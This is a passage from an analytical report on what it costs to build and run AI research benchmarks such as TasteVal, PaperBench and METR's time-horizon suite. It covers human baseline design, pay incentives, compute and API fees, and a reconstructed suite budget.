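scaled score = (s − b) / (r − b)

where s is the agent's score, b the lower anchor and r the reference. A submission no better than the lower anchor then gets 0, and one equal to the reference gets 1. The table applies both methods to the agent's best results on three tasks, with the paper's strongest older method as the lower anchor. The last two columns are arithmetic.

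| Task | Older method | Agent | Reference | Agent ÷ reference | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning (accuracy, %) | 86.75 | 80.42 | 88.01 | 0.91 | −5.0 |
| Replay buffers (average return) | 3,395 | 1,407 | 4,102 | 0.34 | −2.8 |
| Time-series explanation (first metric) | 0.448 | 0.589 | 0.463 | 1.27 | 9.4 |

In continual learning, the agent reached 91% of the reference score but was still well below a method whose code it had been given. The simple ratio doesn't show this shortfall, and the scaled score exaggerates it because the two anchors are only 1.26 points apart. The builders excluded some papers with gaps of one or two points, but published improvements are often small. The choice of metric also matters. On the second metric for time-series explanation, the agent's best result was 0.525, below the older method's 0.573.

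An original task lets the builder set the anchors further apart. Jaffe and Sherburn make each naive baseline by hand, which takes much less labor than making a strong solution. For the multilingual task, the baseline might be a random selection of documents. The upper anchor comes from as few as two expert attempts. Another expert might have scored higher, which would have raised the anchor and lowered every model's score relative to people.

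## Paying people to attempt the tasks

Evaluators cannot interpret a score on an original task until skilled people have attempted the task. These attempts set the top of the scale in TasteVal and the length of each task in METR's time-horizon work. Both would change if the evaluators hired different people, paid them differently or gave them other tools.

METR's baselines in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* cover three sets of tasks. HCAST supplied 97 tasks, mostly in software, that take from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research tasks of eight hours each. METR staff timed themselves on the remaining 66, which take seconds. METR used more than 800 baselines totaling 2,529 hours, and those 66 tasks account for about two of the hours (calculated). The table compares HCAST and RE-Bench with PaperBench and TasteVal.

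| | HCAST | RE-Bench | PaperBench | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity | Same pool | 8 people with or studying for machine learning PhDs | 24 researchers |
| Attempts | About 460 | About 100 (arithmetic) | 12, on four papers | 24, on eight tasks |
| Time allowed | Up to 8 paid hours | 8 hours | Up to four weeks, part-time | 40 processor hours |
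| Result used | Geometric mean time of successes | Mean score | Best of three | Best of two or more |
| AI help | None | Allowed | Allowed | AI coder only |

### Whom to recruit

David Rein, a METR researcher, said in episode 47 of AXRP, a podcast about risks from AI, that METR wants its baseliners to be people who would normally do this kind of work, because the time a random person needs has little bearing on any real job. Its baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended a university ranked in the world's top 100.

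Speed depends on familiarity with the code as well as skill. METR also gave its contractors real problems that its staff had already solved in one of its own code repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. On one problem, a maintainer took 5 minutes and a contractor took 81. On another, a maintainer took 20 minutes, while a contractor took 113 and produced a fix that still needed changes. The AI systems succeeded as often as METR would expect from the contractors' times, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict. The comparison covered only about five problems, but a difference this large could turn a one-hour task into a one-day task.

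People hired to attempt an original task won't have seen it before, though they may know the field. Jaffe and Sherburn chose people with research experience directly related to their task, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before starting. During this time the experts saw only a high-level summary of the problem. At $119 an hour, the reading would cost $476 to $1,904 per person, or about $11,000 to $46,000 for all 24 experts.

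Starace and colleagues screened applicants' CVs and then tested them on machine learning and on git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. They assigned each person to the papers that person felt most confident about replicating. This matching reduces the number of attempts that fail for lack of background, but it also means the baseline measures how specialists perform. Company staff working outside their specialties would score lower.

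Baselines are far cheaper when the tasks are short and need no specialist. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 fact checkers through Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants, at £15 an hour. They answered an average of 18 questions each in about 53 minutes. This works out to roughly £5,700 in pay for more than 7,600 answers. That is less than the cost of one expert attempt in TasteVal, unless a pound is worth more than $1.60.

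*Human participants in AI research* (2023), a guide to ethics and reporting, recommends that researchers state where they found participants and how they sampled them. Hiring through personal contacts is cheap, but the results may not apply to anyone outside that circle. Baselines for AI R&D tasks are especially prone to this problem because few people are qualified and many of them know each other.

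### What to pay, and for what

An expert attempt in TasteVal cost $9,123 on average, including salary, processor time and fees for the AI systems that ran the experiments. The median expert worked 67 hours, which comes to $7,973 at $119 an hour. Forty processor hours at $2.50 each add $100. The remaining $1,050 or so covers AI fees and any difference between the median and average working time. At that average, all 24 attempts cost about $219,000, or $27,000 per task. The total is higher if the average excludes the paid reading.

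Rein said from memory that METR's HCAST baselines cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. METR's hours support the upper part of that range. If the 100 or so RE-Bench attempts took eight hours each, about 1,700 of METR's hours remain for HCAST. At $100 an hour, the rate in METR's bounty example, those hours would cost about $170,000.

METR paid baseliners bonuses for completing a task and for finishing faster than others. A speed bonus makes sense when the purpose is to measure time, but METR found that its scheme also rewarded guessing or giving up. Suppose a baseliner has spent two hours on a hard task and sees a 20% chance of finishing in four more. Another task offers an 80% chance of success in two hours. The baseliner would earn more by giving up on the first task and switching to the second, which brings an average of 0.4 success bonuses per hour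 instead of 0.05.

METR saw the effect when it calculated a time horizon for the baseliners using the same method as for AI systems. The baseliners were paid for up to eight hours per task, so their horizon should have been about eight hours. It was about 1.5 hours, which METR considers artificially low.

The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how much people's motivation can affect a comparison between them and AI models. It uses a different kind of time horizon, based on where the success curves of models and people intersect. Its author calculates that the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would be only 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's baseliners on the longest tasks. Nobody has measured that factor of two. The assumption had a much smaller effect on the author's forecast of when AI would reach human level, moving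 it from early to late 2026.

Paying by the hour removes the reason to quit early, but also the reason to hurry. The lack of hurry matters less when everyone has the same budget and the evaluator measures the score, as in TasteVal. For RE-Bench, METR likewise told people to get the best score possible in eight hours. *Human participants in AI research* recommends reporting average pay and, where appropriate, base pay, bonuses and the minimum hourly rate. The guide treats pay as a matter of ethics and transparency, but readers of a baseline also need the bonus rules to judge whether a failure means the task was hard.

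### How many attempts per task

METR calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. Two baselines of 2 and 8 hours give a length of 4 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 5. METR prefers the geometric mean because baseline times are roughly log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, and one very slow person would dominate an ordinary average.

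More attempts make the length more precise, but with diminishing returns. Suppose that a single baseline is typically wrong by a factor of two. The geometric mean of n independent baselines is then typically wrong by a factor of

2^(1/√n)

which is 1.41 for four baselines and 1.19 for 16. HCAST has about 3.8 successful baselines for each task with a measured time, if all 286 successes that METR reports belong to HCAST (arithmetic). Under the same assumption, a typical HCAST length would be off by about 40%. Errors like these partly cancel across a suite as long as they are independent.

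Starace and colleagues used the best of three attempts on each paper, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best of at least two on each task. The best score sets a higher bar than the average, and the bar rises with the number of attempts, k. If k people and one newcomer come from the same pool, each of the k + 1 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the newcomer beats the best of the others with probability 1/(k + 1). The last column of the table also assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

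| Attempts (k) | Chance that another person from the pool beats the best | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.85 |
| 5 | 17% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 9% | 1.54 |

Jaffe and Sherburn average a model's six runs on each task but keep only the best human attempt. If a model's scores had the same distribution as the experts' scores, only a quarter of its runs would beat the best of three experts, so the model would look worse than the experts even though it was equal to a typical one in the pool. METR sets a lower bar on RE-Bench, where it counts a run as a success if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. A claim that a system "matches experts" can therefore mean different things on the two suites.

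The 24 attempts in TasteVal average three per task, but the guaranteed minimum is two. If some tasks had more attempts than others, the best score on those tasks, which sets the bar, tends to be higher just because of the extra attempts. An evaluator can correct for this by calculating the expected best of two attempts for every task. For example, if three attempts scored 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, the best scores in the three possible pairs are 0.7, 1.0 and 1.0, so the expected best of two is 0.9.

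*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, recommends that evaluators briefly justify summarizing human performance with any measure other than the mean or the one they use for the model. A reasonable justification for using the best attempt is that one or two recruits may be a poor match for the task. Publishing every attempt would let readers apply whichever measure they prefer.

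### How long an attempt should last

PaperBench shows why the length of an attempt matters. Starace and colleagues compared people with OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024, and saved each attempt at several points to see how its score changed. At first o1 was ahead, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and overtook o1 after 24 hours, so a 12-hour limit would have favored the model. On the three papers with the longest human attempts, the best human attempts reached 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1.

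Long attempts are expensive, so Starace and colleagues ran theirs in stages. Three people attempted each paper for a week, and only the one with the best result continued for the remaining three weeks. If each person worked 20 hours in the first week and a full attempt took 48 hours, three full attempts would take 144 hours, while the staged design would take 88 (3 × 20 + 28), or 39% less.

Paying only the early leader to continue saves money, but that person's final score may be lower than the best the three would have reached. Someone who spends the first week understanding the paper and building a careful foundation could score poorly at that point but have the best score after four weeks. The comparison over time is also harder to interpret, because the later scores come only from people who did well early. Staging works best when early scores predict final ones, and an evaluator could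 check this by letting all three people finish on one or two tasks.

Evaluators also need to decide what counts as an hour. PaperBench's participants included on their timesheets the hours when their machines ran experiments unattended, even overnight, so 48 recorded hours include less than 48 hours of labor. TasteVal's budget of 40 processor hours excludes thinking time, which the evaluator still pays for. A second limit of 120 hours covers all elapsed time, and none of the experts reached it.

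Some of the paid time goes to learning the evaluation setup. One of TasteVal's AI monitors rejects experiment proposals that break the rules or leave too much undecided. In the best expert attempts, it rejected an average of 5.6 out of 49 proposals, compared with 0.5 out of 24 for Claude Opus 5.5. Three quarters of the rejections of human proposals were for missing detail. These rejections became 69% less frequent between the first and last ten processor hours, which suggests that people were learning what the system required. Rejected experiments use no processor time, but rewriting them takes people time. A short practice task could let people learn the requirements before the timed attempt begins.

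METR found a similar overhead when its staff watched recordings of 50 baselines. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. Across all the recordings, they spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known. An AI system that remembers every command saves that time, so part of its advantage on short tasks may come from recall rather than skill at solving the problem.

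### Which AI tools baseliners may use

METR did not let HCAST baseliners use AI tools, and it discarded attempts that broke this rule. Baseliners worked in the same environment as the AI agents while METR recorded their screens and audio. METR allowed AI tools for RE-Bench and warns that the human scores may therefore be too high. PaperBench's participants could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. Their main restriction was the same list of forbidden websites that applied to the agents.

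TasteVal's experts could use an AI coder, but they could not use any other AI to design experiments or interpret results. This rule fits Jaffe and Sherburn's aim of measuring judgment rather than implementation. It is harder to enforce than a complete ban on AI, because the experiment logs don't show whether an expert asked a chatbot for the next idea.

Whether baseliners should use AI assistants depends on the comparison an evaluator wants. A company deciding whether to give a project to an AI agent would otherwise give it to employees who use AI every day, so baseliners with assistants are the realistic comparison. But if better assistants halved the time people need, so that an eight-hour task took four hours, an unchanged AI system would appear to have half its former time horizon. Unaided people are the better standard for a scale that has to last several years, though they are becoming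 harder to find.

Vague rules create another problem. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, participants could consult AI tools but were not to rely on them exclusively, and the software disabled copying and pasting. A participant who checked a single fact with a chatbot and one who asked it for most of the answer could both believe they had followed the instruction.

### Failed attempts and long tasks

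People often fail, even on tasks in their own field. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports 286 successes in 558 attempts (51%) on HCAST and RE-Bench combined. An appendix gives the same 286 successes in about 460 attempts (62%) on HCAST alone. The higher figure is probably the better guide to HCAST, because RE-Bench participants had no target score to reach. Some of the other HCAST attempts were also excluded for technical reasons or for breaking the rules. The success rate on longer tasks was often below 50%.

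METR uses only successful attempts to calculate task length, so each failure costs money without adding a time. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, evaluators can expect (1 − p)/p failures for every success. With T hours for a success and F hours for a failure, the average number of paid hours per success is

T + F × (1 − p)/p

which simplifies to T/p when failures take as long as successes. The table assumes this, along with pay of $119 an hour and success rates chosen for illustration.

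| Task length | Success rate | Paid hours per success | Cost per success | Chance that four attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 50% | 16 | $1,904 | 6% |
| 40 hours | 25% | 160 | $19,040 | 32% |

The longer task takes five times as long but costs ten times as much for each measured completion time. If people who fail give up halfway, the costs fall to $1,428 and $11,900, and the longer task still costs more than eight times as much. An evaluator who pays for four attempts at every 40-hour task would get no completion time for almost a third of the tasks (last column).

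Rein expects baselines to become quite expensive once tasks take weeks or months, although he said creating the tasks still cost more. METR counts a working month as 167 hours. At a 25% success rate, getting three successes on one month-long task would take 12 attempts on average and cost about $238,000 (our calculation), more than all the human attempts in TasteVal cost.

Leaving out failures also makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose four people attempt a task with an eight-hour limit. Two finish, after 4 and 6 hours, and the others are still working at the limit. The successes average 5 hours, but the other two people need more than 8. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a study, can include this information. If the chance of finishing in the next hour stays constant, the estimated average is the total time worked divided by the number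 of successes, or (4 + 6 + 8 + 8)/2 = 13 hours.

But 13 hours would be too long if the other two failed because they were bored or lacked some piece of knowledge. METR believes that many of its baseliners failed for such reasons, which do not apply to AI systems, and this is one reason it excludes failed attempts. Rein would like to use them but thinks that using them well would take more attempts per task. METR accepts that its method probably underestimates how long the longest tasks take, which would make AI systems look less capable than they are.

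Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that tasks of similar length can require very different expertise. People who can multiply two-digit numbers by hand need a couple of minutes, and people who can solve a simple differential equation may need about the same, but far fewer people can do the second. Rein replied that METR is trying to separate the length of a task from the expertise it requires. AI systems already answer questions that most people can't but fail at longer everyday chores, and he thinks length may capture more of what they lack, though he called the question open.

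Evaluators can avoid most of this difficulty by fixing the time and measuring the score, as RE-Bench, PaperBench and TasteVal do. Every valid attempt then gives a result, and the labor cost is roughly proportional to the length of the attempt. But evaluators don't get a measured completion time, which they would need to calculate a time horizon.

### Estimating times instead of measuring them

METR's researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 of the 169 tasks they counted, all 21 of them in HCAST. They based these estimates on the lengths of similar tasks and of attempts made during quality checks, which had not followed the strict rules for baselines.

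When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the number of tasks of at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but the number of those with measured times fell from six to five. The other 26 have estimated lengths. These estimates matter because the strongest models succeed on most shorter tasks, so their time horizons depend heavily on the long ones. This was less of a concern in the original suite, where the tasks used to calculate time horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

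The formula for the time horizon shows what an error in these estimates does. METR models the probability that an AI system succeeds on a task of length t as

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where h is the system's 50% time horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 at zero. Only the ratio of h to t matters. If every task really takes twice as long as METR believes, every horizon is also twice as long, but the rate of progress stays the same.

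Errors that affect only the long tasks also distort the rate. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour, based on measured times, and a model released a year later has a horizon of eight hours, based on estimates. The horizon has doubled three times, or once every four months. If the long tasks actually take twice as long as estimated, the second horizon is 16 hours and the doubling time is three months. If they take half as long, the doubling time is six months.

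Annotators' time estimates may have distorted METR's results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The annotators estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. For the easiest problems, their estimates were especially low compared with the times METR's contractors needed. Weaker models mostly solve easy problems, so low estimates would make their time horizons too short and later progress look faster. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. METR regards the estimates as a possible explanation, but the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways.

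It is unknown whether METR's time estimates for its long tasks are too short or too long. METR's own staff made many of the attempts to check whether tasks were possible, and people who know a task's design may finish sooner than an outsider, so estimates based on those attempts may be too short. But an estimator who has never seen anyone finish a task might overlook a shortcut and overestimate the time needed.

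For evaluations without a human baseline, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that evaluators explain why they have none, offer another reference point and, if it rests on expert judgment, briefly describe how they obtained that judgment. Evaluators who use estimated task lengths could go further and have the same estimators also estimate tasks with measured times. If those estimates were consistently 30% too low, the evaluators could correct the estimates for unmeasured tasks, at least those of similar length. METR has only five measured tasks of eight hours or more, so it has little data for calibrating estimates of long tasks, and each additional measurement at that length costs thousands of dollars at expert rates.

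## Paying for compute and trial runs

Evaluators need computing for three purposes: trial runs of AI agents on a task still being revised, machines for baseliners, and evaluations of each new model. Most published prices are for evaluating models. Jaffe and Sherburn include processor time in the cost of an expert attempt. Starace and colleagues describe their baseliners' machines but don't give a price for them in the main text. Neither team reports the cost of its trial runs, so a builder has to estimate it from the cost of a normal run.

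### What one evaluation run costs

In early 2025, Starace and colleagues estimated that running o1 on one PaperBench paper for 12 hours cost about $400 in API fees, the developer's charge for using its model. One run on each of the 20 papers would cost about $8,000, and grading added $1,320 (20 × $66). The agent also used an A10, a less powerful processor than an H100, and Starace and colleagues rented another to rerun the finished code. The second rental was usually short, because the agents' scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes. Each agent could also spend up to $1,000 of OpenAI credit on its experiments, and the $400 may not include that spending.

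In TasteVal, a run with Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average. Of this, $100 paid for 40 H100 hours at $2.50 each, and about $182 went to API fees for the model, the AI coder and the other AI systems that support the run. Jaffe and Sherburn ran the model six times on each of the seven tasks it accepted, for a total of $11,844. If all 20 models they evaluated had used their full budget in six runs on each of the eight tasks, the H100 time alone would have cost $96,000 (20 × 48 × $100).

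The separate coder accounts for a large part of the API fees. When Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 4.8 both design the experiments and write the code, fees fell from $190 to $101 per run, and the compute multiplier hardly changed (0.80 instead of 0.84). Over 48 runs, the $89 difference adds up to about $4,300. They pay for the separate coder to keep coding skill out of the measurement, but evaluators who want to measure design and coding together could save the money.

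*ResearchGym* capped each GPT-5 run at 12 hours on one A100, an older data-center processor, and $10 in API fees. It reports average fees of $4.31 for the main part of each task. Twelve hours of compute would add $30 at TasteVal's H100 price, which is probably too high for an A100. Three runs on each of the five tasks would therefore cost at most $600.

The highest costs are for a suite of tasks mostly outside machine learning. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 77 long command-line tasks, some of which they built with a partly automated method. They estimate that running all the tasks once cost $285 with Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 and $30,581 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra accounts for more than half of the roughly $56,000 total for all 15 models (calculated).

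| Benchmark | Model | Limit per run | Cost per run | One run on every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | o1 | 12 hours | $466, without processor | $9,320 |
| TasteVal | Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 H100 hours | $282 | $1,974 (seven tasks) |
| *ResearchGym* | GPT-5 | 12 hours and $10 in fees | At most $40 | At most $200 |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Hunyuan hy4 | 3 hours | $3.71 | $285 |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 3 hours | $397 | $30,581 |

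Some figures in the last column are calculated, and the *ResearchGym* figures assume $2.50 per processor hour. An evaluator cannot set a fixed price for testing a new model on a suite, because the same 77 tasks cost over 100 times as much to run with one model as with another.

### Why long runs are expensive

An agent normally sends the model its whole history at every step, so each step costs more than the one before. If each step adds a tokens to the history, an agent that takes n steps sends a total of

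a × (1 + 2 + ... + n) = a × n(n + 1)/2

tokens. A run three times as long therefore costs about nine times as much. In a three-hour run with evenly spaced steps, the three hours would account for about 11%, 33% and 56% of the cost. Li and colleagues found shares of 18%, 31% and 51%.

Prompt caching reduces this cost, because developers charge less for text that the model has recently processed. Li and colleagues used list prices without this discount, so the real increase over time was probably smaller. In preliminary experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn made a small change to their software to use caching better, which cut the fees for the model under test about fivefold while its performance stayed the same. They also limited the history to 200,000 tokens, which stops the cost per step from rising indefinitely. Models that could handle much longer histories did equally well under this limit.

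Between 83% and 99% of the money spent running Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, depending on the model, went to tasks the model never solved. Unsuccessful runs usually continue to the limit, while successful ones can stop early. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $101 per task it solved and $664 per task it did not. Hard tasks stay useful for longer as models improve, but they are also the most expensive to run.

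Li and colleagues chose the three-hour limit to control costs. A one-hour limit would have cut spending by 82% but missed 42% of the solutions. It would also have moved Hunyuan hy4 from fourth place to ninth. That model took 141 seconds per step, compared with 23 for the fastest model, so results under a time limit depend partly on how quickly a company's servers respond.

Older models often gained little from more time. *ResearchGym* gave the best GPT-5 run on each task another 12 hours and $10, but the results didn't improve. On PaperBench, extending o1's runs from 12 to 36 hours raised its average score only from 24.4% to 26.0%. But o1 had scored 13.2% with software that let it end its run early. Starace and colleagues raised that to 24.4% by making it use all the available time and changing its instructions, so cheap runs that end early can understate a model's ability.

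Newer models make better use of a long budget. In TasteVal, 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their result after the first 30 processor hours, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1. A shorter budget would still have ranked the models in nearly the same order. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results as if every run had ended after 10 hours, the ranking had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the ranking after 40. Stopping at 10 hours would save $75 of processor time per run, plus some API fees. However, the models were working to a 40-hour budget and might have planned differently with 10 hours. Shorter budgets also made progress from one model to the next look slower.

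Evaluators also have to decide whether to give models and people equal compute or equal money. An expert attempt in TasteVal cost about 32 times as much as a run with Claude Opus 5.5, and Jaffe and Sherburn think that models could do much better with the same budget. In one test, they made Claude Opus 5.0 think more between experiments. The runs cost 53% more, and the model's compute multiplier rose by an estimated 38%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 14% fall to a 118% rise, so the benefit of extra thinking is uncertain.

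### Trial runs and baseliners' machines

Each revision of a task can require new trial runs. If a task needed six full-length runs at $282 each, they would cost $1,692, as much as evaluating Claude Opus 5.5 on the task. Eight such tasks would cost $13,536, and trials on discarded tasks would add to that. A builder can check for missing files with a short run of a cheap model, but testing whether a task is already too easy requires one of the strongest models and probably the full budget.

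Some trial compute goes into developing the evaluation software. Jaffe and Sherburn compared different ways of running the models and found that their AI coder sometimes stopped because of provider errors or because it gave up, so they added software to restart it. They also repeated 24 experiments nine times each, for a total of 216 training runs, to measure how much scores vary by chance. *ResearchGym* also required compute to adjust its agent and rerun the papers' original methods.

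Renting machines for baseliners costs little compared with paying the baseliners. Renting an H100 for TasteVal's whole 120-hour limit would cost $300 at $2.50 an hour, whereas the median expert's time cost nearly $8,000. Part-time work can make the rental more expensive. PaperBench's baseliners had up to four weeks, or 672 hours. Leaving a machine on throughout would cost $1,680 at the same H100 rate, which is too high for an A10. An evaluator can avoid most of this cost by switching the machine off between sessions.

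GPU availability can be a bigger problem than price. Starace and colleagues could not get enough A10s, so four of the 12 human attempts used the more powerful A100. The researchers expect this had little effect on the scores because they reran everyone's final code on an A10. A faster machine would be a serious advantage in a task that measures how far people get in a fixed number of processor hours.

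### How cheaper computing makes tasks less realistic

Builders keep costs down by using one processor, fast scoring and small models. Twelve hours on eight H100s would cost $240 at TasteVal's price, compared with $30 on one. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that their tasks may overstate how good models are at real research, partly because a single H100 is far below the scale of frontier development and because the results are easy to check.

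Using one processor also changes which skills the task tests. In TasteVal, the solver runs one experiment at a time and can learn from each before designing the next. A company with a large cluster can run many experiments at once, but it has to choose them all before seeing any results. A compute multiplier of 2 therefore does not mean the model would need only half as many processors. Jaffe and Sherburn think skill with parallel experiments is probably improving faster than the skill they measure, in which case their tasks would understate the rate of progress.

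Scoring needs to be fast because it uses up part of the 40 processor hours. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run. Scoring them all would take 4 hours at 10 minutes each, but 24 hours at an hour each, which would leave only 16 for training. But fast scoring also gives solvers quick and reliable feedback, which researchers at the frontier often lack. A solver that is good at trying an idea and checking the score may be much worse at deciding what to do when a result takes a week.

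Builders who use small models can't test whether a solver knows which results will hold at a larger scale. In the multilingual task, for example, the solver only has to find the best text for a model of 33.5 million parameters. A different selection might be better for a model a thousand times larger, but the solver would get no credit for predicting that. Frontier developers often have to make this kind of prediction because they can't afford to test every idea at full size.

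Limited compute also restricts which subjects a suite can cover. *ResearchGym* excluded papers that needed more than 24 gigabytes of processor memory. One was a paper on answering questions from retrieved documents, which required models with about 7 billion parameters. These models did not fit, and compressing them would have changed the results of the older methods used for comparison. *ResearchGym* also excluded papers whose datasets were too large or whose training took too long, even when one processor was enough.

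These limits matter most when someone uses a suite to forecast AI progress. Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's growth rate into two existing forecasting models, assuming that neither the small scale nor the lack of parallel work changes the rate. They call the results naive extrapolations. Testing the assumption would require at least a few larger-scale tasks, which would cost much more per run.

### PaperBench's code-only variant

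Starace and colleagues also released PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version of PaperBench in which agents only have to write the code. Nobody runs the finished code to reproduce the paper's results, and the judge ignores the requirements for execution and results. This removes the need for a graphics processor and cuts grading costs by 85%, from $66 to about $10 per submission. They predicted that runs could also be half as long, which would reduce the API fees for 20 papers from $8,000 to $4,000. Adding grading costs gives a predicted total of $4,200 instead of $9,320.

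The cheaper version is a poor substitute for the full benchmark. For o1, the correlation between the two scores is only 0.48, so a straight-line prediction from the code-only score explains about 23% of the variation in the full score (0.48²). Starace and colleagues give the line as

full score = 0.45 × code-only score + 0.05

The average code-only score for o1 was 43.4%, from which the formula predicts a full score of 24.5%. The actual average was 24.4%, but this match is weak evidence that the formula is accurate, because a line fitted in the usual way always passes through the averages. Predictions for individual papers would be much less accurate.

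The correlation also comes from a single model, o1. It probably shows whether o1 did well on the same papers in both versions, but it cannot show whether the cheaper, code-only version would rank different models correctly. An agent that writes plausible code but never gets it to run could do well on the code-only version and fail the full one. Starace and colleagues recommend the code-only version only as a rough, preliminary indication of performance. An evaluator could use it to find obvious problems with an agent before paying for full runs.

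## Adding up the budget for a suite

A suite's total budget is the sum of its one-off costs, the money spent on rejected tasks and its recurring costs:

total = N × (B + S + a × H) + X × R + M × N × r × E

The table defines the symbols and gives their values for TasteVal.

| Symbol | Meaning | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| N | Tasks in the finished suite | 8 |
| B | Design and implementation per task | $3,570 (30 hours at an assumed $119) |
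| S | Scorer and reference solution per task | Probably included in B |
| a | Human attempts per task | 3 on average |
| H | Cost per human attempt | $9,123 |
| X | Rejected tasks | Unpublished |
| R | Average spending on a rejected task | Unpublished |
| M | Models evaluated | 20 |
| r | Runs per model on each task | 6 |
| E | Cost per run | $282 for Claude Opus 5.5 |

### A reconstructed budget for TasteVal

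Jaffe and Sherburn publish averages but no total, so this budget is reconstructed from those averages. Designing and implementing eight tasks costs $28,560, and 24 expert attempts cost $218,952. The total is $247,512, or about $31,000 per task. Design and implementation make up 12% of the total.

Some of these inputs are uncertain. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and mention "all 24 human runs" in an appendix, so each expert apparently made one attempt. They don't say whether the $9,123 includes the 4 to 16 hours of paid reading. If it doesn't, the total is between $259,000 and $293,000. The design estimate uses their $119 hourly rate for the experts' time, not a rate for their own. At $200 an hour, design would cost $48,000 and make up 18% of the total.

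Evaluating one model with six runs on each of the eight tasks costs $13,536 at the price for Claude Opus 5.5. At that price, evaluating about 18 models would cost as much as building the suite, and evaluating 20 would cost about $271,000. The true figure is uncertain because API fees differ between models, but a group that tests many models should expect to spend as much on running its suite as on building it.

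Reducing the number of human attempts is the quickest way to cut the construction cost. The last row of the table assumes that nobody attempts the tasks and an expert instead spends eight hours estimating how long each one would take.

| Human work per task | Total for eight tasks | Cost per task | Design share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three attempts | $247,512 | $30,939 | 12% |
| Two attempts | $174,528 | $21,816 | 16% |
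| One attempt | $101,544 | $12,693 | 28% |
| Estimate only | $36,176 | $4,522 | 79% |

TasteVal could not use estimates because its compute multiplier requires human scores. A time-horizon suite needs only task lengths, so estimating them can save a lot of money.

Those estimates may be unreliable. The LessWrong post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task that no baseliner completed. METR based its estimate mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited, and both the tester and the contributor earned more if the tester reported more hours. METR's data list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

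Yet the trend hardly changed when the contributor repeated METR's analysis without the estimated tasks. METR may have corrected the estimates well. The contributor also suggests that AI systems failed most of these tasks, so the tasks' exact lengths made little difference at the time.

### Why METR's costs were divided differently

Rein told AXRP that creating the tasks for METR's time-horizon work cost more than baselining them. In TasteVal, design is by far the smaller of the two costs. Much of the difference probably comes from the length of the attempts.

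In a reply to the contributor's *Notes*, an author of METR's paper wrote that METR had spent over $150,000 on baselining, plus additional money on the bounty and baselining infrastructure. METR's attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench lasted a calculated average of about 4.5 hours, whereas the median expert in TasteVal worked for 67 hours. If each of the 104 tasks in METR's two sets had cost $3,570 to design, the total design cost would have been about $371,000. With baselining counted as $150,000, design would account for 71% of the combined cost.

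If builders and baseliners earn the same hourly rate and a task takes 30 hours to build, three human attempts cost more than building the task when each attempt lasts over 10 hours. Longer tasks may take longer to build, which would raise that threshold. But evaluators who move from one-day tasks to one-week tasks will probably spend more on human attempts than on building the tasks.

### Paying for rejected tasks

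In TasteVal, a task abandoned halfway through design would cost $1,785, and one abandoned after implementation would cost $3,570. A task found to be faulty only after three expert attempts would cost $30,939.

Rejected candidates can take up most of the budget when each candidate is cheap. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark from outside AI research, tests how well AI agents reason about what others know or intend. It generated candidate tasks automatically for $0.74 each and kept about one in 13, so each accepted task cost $9.70, with more than 90% of that spent on rejected candidates. That price excludes human baselines, so it is more of a lower limit for automated construction than a guide to what an AI R&D task costs.

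### What the cheaper suites leave out

SUPER's tasks are probably the least expensive AI research tasks with a published price, at about $146 each in payments to experts. TasteVal's tasks cost over 200 times as much. SUPER paid for roughly four or five hours of work per task at $30 to $40 an hour, while TasteVal paid for about 200 hours at $119, assuming the average expert worked as long as the median one. The real gap is smaller because SUPER's price leaves out the team's own labor.

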